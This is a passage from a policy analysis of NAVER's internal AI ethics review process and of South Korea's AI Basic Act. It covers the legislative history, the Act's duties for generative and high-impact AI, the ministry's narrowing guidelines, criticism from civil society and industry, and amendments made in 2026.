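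CHEC 2.0 applies the new framework to each service. Its name now includes safety as well as ethics, and it tracks AI use across the whole company, from planning to evaluation after launch. Service teams carry out the process with guidance from the AI Safety Center, which is part of the chief corporate responsibility officer's organisation. The board's risk management committee makes the final decision and could in principle stop a launch, whereas the first CHEC left open who could do so.

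SAPI still has a documented but vague role. NAVER's 2026 framework names it as a partner in "AI policy collaboration" and separately mentions advice from independent outside experts, whom it does not identify. The framework does not mention Im, and NAVER's accounts of CHEC do not record Im reviewing any particular service.

### Whether the Principles change products

NAVER has described its procedures in some detail but has published very little about their results. The 2022 case study covers the taxonomy, the matrix and the design choices behind the three services. NAVER has not published how many consultations CHEC has held, what the policy team advised, or how often a product team disagreed. The chief executive's letter in the company's integrated report for 2023 (NAVER, 2024) counts stronger AI safety based on the Principles among the year's achievements, but does not name any service.

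The case study shows that NAVER changed details of the service. It simplified a sentence, limited memory, and decided how often to mention that the caller is a machine. These choices affected users, but a competent team would also make most of them to keep a product pleasant and lawful, and the case study does not separate the effect of the Principles from that of ordinary good design. The case study, the Geneva presentation and the two frameworks do not name any service that NAVER stopped or delayed on ethical grounds.

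Few cancelled launches could mean that the consultation process works well or that it does nothing. NAVER and SAPI would argue that cancellations are the wrong test, because early consultation is meant to fix problems before they become reasons to stop a launch. NAVER could help outsiders judge whether the process works by publishing a yearly count of consultations and a few anonymous examples of rejected designs, which would reveal very little to competitors. The progress report it promised in 2021 would have been a natural place for this information.

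Outside review is also limited. SAPI helped write the Principles and the case study, so it cannot audit them. NAVER says it works with Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, but it does not say that either has reviewed CHEC. The closest thing to a critic is the self-regulation committee, which NAVER launched in September 2023 and whose chair, Kwon Hun-yeong, calls it independent. After the committee recommended in 2023 that NAVER test for manipulative design based on users' experience, the company replaced a checklist with assessments by users.

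In its 2025 report, the committee mostly praised NAVER on AI but found one serious gap. It said NAVER needed to put in writing how it would investigate a failure in a commercial AI service, compensate the people harmed and prevent a repetition. According to the committee, NAVER replied that it would look at the issues that came in through its monitoring system. A year later, the new framework gave users channels for feedback and reporting problems, but still included no procedure for compensation.

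## Im on AI legislation and the AI Basic Act

Im's arguments about AI legislation appear in *A Tough Balancing Act*, an article Im wrote with Do Hyun Park of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology and Eunjung Cho of ETH Zurich. The three state that they contributed equally, so the arguments are not Im's alone. The article came out online in July 2024, five months before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, so it discusses the bills that led up to the Act but does not assess the Act itself.

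### Two goals in one bill

Park and colleagues argue that Korea promoted AI first and left regulation for later, until public shocks, rather than a change of government or political mood, changed the debate. The AlphaGo match made people enthusiastic about AI, and the Lee Luda scandal made them doubt that companies could regulate themselves. Afterwards, legislators tried to promote AI and make it safe at the same time, but often had not worked out which goal should take priority when the two conflicted.

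The early bills were mostly about promoting AI. Legislators proposed six between 2017 and 2019, and all lapsed in May 2020. Nine more followed between July 2020 and November 2021. The article mainly compares two of these, which have similar titles but very different contents.

Nearly three-quarters of the text of the Act on Artificial Intelligence, a bill proposed in July 2021, was about developing and using AI. The bill required developers only to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy and set no penalty for failing to. NAVER had used the same verb five months earlier in the English version of its Principles. The bill would have put a similar promise into law without making it much easier to enforce.

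The Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, proposed in November 2021, placed specific duties on developers and operators. Its basic principles included relief for people who suffer damage. It also set up a stricter regime for "high-risk AI", with a deliberative committee, extra duties for companies and rights for users. There were seven high-risk categories:

- AI related to human life
- biometric identification
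- major infrastructure, such as transport, water and electricity
- hiring and personnel evaluation
- essential services, such as emergency services and loan ratings
- state powers that could violate basic rights, such as investigation and prosecution
- immigration, asylum and border control

Lee Luda, a chatbot for casual conversation, would probably not have fit any of these. The bill's general duties might have covered it, but the high-risk rules addressed a different kind of harm from the one that had alarmed the public.

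A third bill, from 2022, kept the high-risk category but required operators only to notify people. It also made "preferential permission and ex-post regulation" a basic tenet of AI policy, meaning companies may release a technology first and the state deals with any harm afterwards. The drafters took this wording from a general law on administrative regulation, as it stood in 2018. The approach works best when harm is easy to see and undo. The problems with Lee Luda's remarks were obvious within weeks, but a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never find out why.

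In 2023 legislators merged several pending bills into one that contained both the permissive clause and strict requirements for high-risk AI. Industry criticized the requirements, civil society groups criticized the clause, and the bill stalled. Another 2023 bill banned some kinds of AI, with criminal penalties, but still referred to preferential permission, a combination that Park and colleagues call incongruous. The ban and the permission are compatible if the permission applies only to AI that the bill leaves legal. But that does not settle how to treat legal high-risk AI, which was the subject of most of the argument.

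### The case for weighing foreign models

The article ends by describing a debate among three groups. Some Koreans want to follow the EU's AI Act and take precautions. Others object that the EU labels types of AI as prohibited or high-risk without enough evidence, so it may regulate too much or too little. A third group, which includes the National Human Rights Commission, criticises bills that try to both prevent and tolerate risks.

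Park and colleagues, who did not side with any of the camps, wanted a mix of measures that would serve both goals in the long run without seriously damaging either when one had to come first. Korea has often borrowed proven laws from abroad, but they expected the Assembly to weigh the merits and drawbacks of each AI proposal instead of adopting a framework that reflects another country's economic and geopolitical conditions. They wrote that this would take "both bold initiative and shrewd restraint".

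This is hard to disagree with, but it would also be hard for a legislator to use. The authors do not specify which duties Korea should adopt, how large the penalties should be, or what evidence would show that ex-post regulation had failed. Their explanation of why the bills kept contradicting themselves is more useful.

They also mention a concern that regulation could inadvertently pick winners. The article does not develop this point, although it is close to Im's field, competition law. The concern is reasonable, because a compliance department costs a start-up proportionately far more than it costs NAVER.

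### How the Act passed

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Sangchul Park, 2026) is the fullest account of what happened next. Sangchul Park, a different person from Im's co-author, also teaches law at Seoul National University. The 2024 article acknowledges Sangchul Park's comments and cites an earlier paper by Park as an example of criticism of the EU approach. Park is also a participant. In 2021 Park advised the science ministry against copying the EU, and later joined the presidential council on AI strategy.

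In August 2023 the human rights commission recommended deleting the merged bill's permissive clause and adding human rights impact assessments. The bill lapsed in 2024 when the Assembly's term ended. In the new Assembly, legislators proposed 19 bills. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's summary, five came from the ruling party of the time, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides. That fits the 2024 article's claim that the debate did not simply follow party politics.

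The committee in charge merged the bills in November 2024. During its review it dropped the permissive clause and changed "high-risk" to "high-impact", a term from a Canadian bill that expired weeks later. On 17 December the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee said the Assembly should pass the bill and fix any gaps by amendment. The Assembly passed it on 26 December.

The Assembly only partly met the expectation that it would weigh foreign models. It took the law's basic structure from the EU but left out the EU's list of prohibited practices and set much milder penalties. It also took some inspiration from a vetoed California bill for its rules on the most powerful models. The Assembly therefore seems to have been selective about what it borrowed. But Park describes a ministry that cared more about speed than quality and combined promotion and regulation in one law so that every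 side would get something. Park also accuses the ministry of wanting to extend its authority, which is harder to verify and rests partly on Park's own observations.

The law still has two goals. Its first article lists human rights and dignity alongside national competitiveness, according to the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

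### What the Act requires

The Act applies to "AI business operators", meaning those who develop and provide AI and those who use it to provide products or services. It does not apply to ordinary users, who make most deepfakes, or to defence and national security. Large foreign operators, such as those averaging at least a million users in Korea in the last quarter of the year, must appoint a representative there.

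Operators must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI, and must label what it produces. A logo or a line of text is enough for output viewed inside the service. Output that users download or share needs either a visible or audible mark, or a machine-readable mark accompanied by at least one notice that people can see or hear. Deepfakes always need a mark that people can perceive.

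The Act defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in one of the areas the Act lists. These include energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans, public services and the evaluation of school pupils. The list is narrower in places than the one in the November 2021 bill. The Act covers biometric data only in criminal investigations and arrests, while the bill covered biometric identification in general, which would have included the face recognition NAVER supplied for an English test.

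Operators must check whether their AI is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm whether it is. If it is, they must manage risks, plan how to explain its results as far as technically feasible, protect users, have people oversee it and keep records. They must also "endeavor" to assess its effects on basic rights before launch, but face no fine or order if they do not.

Developers of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the ministry. These duties apply if training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. According to Park, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold by early 2026.

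The ministry can order a company to correct or suspend a service, and fines go up to 30 million won (about US$20,000). A fine of that size would have little effect on a company like NAVER, so the power to suspend a service matters more.

For now the ministry is not imposing even these penalties. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported a grace period on fines of at least a year from 22 January 2026, so it still covers companies in December 2026. During this time the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. The duties already apply, but for now the state in practice steps in only after serious harm, which is close to the ex-post regulation the Assembly removed from the text.

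### Whom the Act protects

Park's main criticism concerns rules that the ministry wrote after the Act passed. Many businesses that only use AI feared that the Act would cover them. The ministry could have asked the Assembly to amend the Act, but instead used guidelines to interpret "AI business operator" narrowly.

Park gives the example of hiring software that one company develops, a second resells, and a third uses to choose staff. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect the job applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the hiring company is a "user" rather than an operator, so the developer and the reseller must protect the hiring company. The applicant is an "affected person". According to Park, the impact assessment is the only regulatory duty in the AI Basic Act that protects affected persons, and operators need only endeavour to carry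 it out.

The ministry also narrowed the high-impact category. Its guideline covers fully automated hiring, so a system that ranks applicants for a human manager would mostly fall outside it, even if the manager nearly always follows the ranking. The ministry has said that little beyond highly automated self-driving cars currently counts as high-impact, and that the rules target future risks.

The ministry's approach spared many businesses, and its guideline on operators' duties recommends considering affected people. But Park is right that the approach puts the duties on the wrong businesses. A developer cannot easily monitor how thousands of customers use its software, while a hospital or an employer can see what happens to its own patients or applicants. Unlike a job applicant, a business customer can also negotiate protection in a contract. The guidelines do not bind courts, and Park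 thinks the more natural reading of the Act would cover businesses that use AI.

### Too weak or too burdensome

Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, criticise the Act for protecting people too little. They want a law closer to the EU's, with outright bans on some uses of AI, and said when the Act took effect that it ignored citizens' safety and human rights. The human rights commission has raised similar concerns. In September 2025 it urged caution about proposals to postpone the regulatory provisions, and in December it asked the ministry to strengthen the draft decree to protect human dignity.

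Park reports these positions but disagrees with the groups about the remedy, preferring separate rules for each sector and arguing that the risks of a medical device and a hiring tool have little in common. But Park and the groups both object that the Act does too little for the people AI systems affect. Their agreement makes the objection more convincing, since the objection does not depend on wanting stricter regulation overall.

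Companies worry about cost and uncertainty. NAVER and Kakao have welcomed the Act's support for industry but expressed concern about its regulation, and start-ups say they are poorly prepared. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government in October 2025 to clarify how developers and the businesses that use their systems should divide responsibility. Park makes the same complaint.

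The most detailed industry-friendly critique is *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF praises the provisions on data, talent and industrial clusters as systematic and forward-looking, but argues that the computing threshold, the labels and the high-impact procedures create paperwork without making companies much more accountable. It is probably right about the threshold, because a model's abilities now also depend on how much computing it uses when it answers. Its proposal to narrow the definition of an AI system to those that raise new governance problems is less convincing. Someone would have to decide which problems are new, and discrimination in hiring is an old problem that AI can make worse.

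### Amendments since January 2026

The Assembly had already amended the Act before it took effect, and most of the changes since then have been about promoting AI. Under amendments in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies consider AI products and services first when buying, and vulnerable groups get support in using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In October the Cabinet approved an amendment to open up more training data from government projects, according to 김's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과* (2026).

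Legislators have also proposed changes to the regulatory part of the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Some would still tighten regulation while others would loosen it. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety, and another would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages staff. A third would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would have developers add machine-readable marks and service providers add visible ones. Park finds this kind of division of roles missing from the Act.

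On 6 November 2026 the presidential council decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, where it plans separate legislation. 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) says the aim is to keep AI laws from overlapping and conflicting. Park and colleagues had noted the same risk of conflict in some of the earliest bills.

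### NAVER's promises and the law

Several of NAVER's voluntary commitments now have a counterpart in the Act, although the match is often loose:

| NAVER's commitment | Counterpart in the AI Basic Act |
|---|---|
| Put human-centred values first | People must oversee high-impact AI |
| Explain AI on request or when necessary | Advance notice for generative and high-impact AI; a plan for explaining high-impact results |
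| Design services that do not harm people | Risk management for high-impact and high-performance AI |
| Assess the impact of high-impact services before launch | Operators must "endeavor" to assess effects on basic rights |
| Avoid unjust discrimination | No general duty; some protection in areas such as hiring and loans |
| Protect privacy beyond legal requirements | No general duty; data protection law applies separately |

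The Act also has articles on ethics principles and on private, self-governing ethics committees, so it allows for the kind of internal process that NAVER runs through CHEC.

Search and shopping are not on the high-impact list, so transparency is the main duty for most of NAVER's business. That duty could affect CareCall, the service that phones older people living alone, which NAVER decided not to have identify itself as an AI in every call. A local official's explanation at sign-up would probably count as advance notice, since the decree accepts service contracts and manuals. But the Act also requires clear notice when artificial sound is hard to tell from real sound. If that covers a lifelike voice on the telephone, NAVER may have to disclose that CareCall is an AI more plainly than it thought was good for the conversation.

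NAVER has promised more than the law requires on impact assessments. Its 2026 framework requires one before the launch of any high-impact service in a special domain, while the Act only requires companies to make an effort to conduct one. NAVER has promised less on compensation, which its self-regulation committee had identified as a serious gap. Under the ministry's guideline, operators of high-impact AI should make efforts to compensate users after an incident, and NAVER's framework has no procedure for this. But the guideline counts business customers as users, so the people harmed by an AI system might still receive no compensation.
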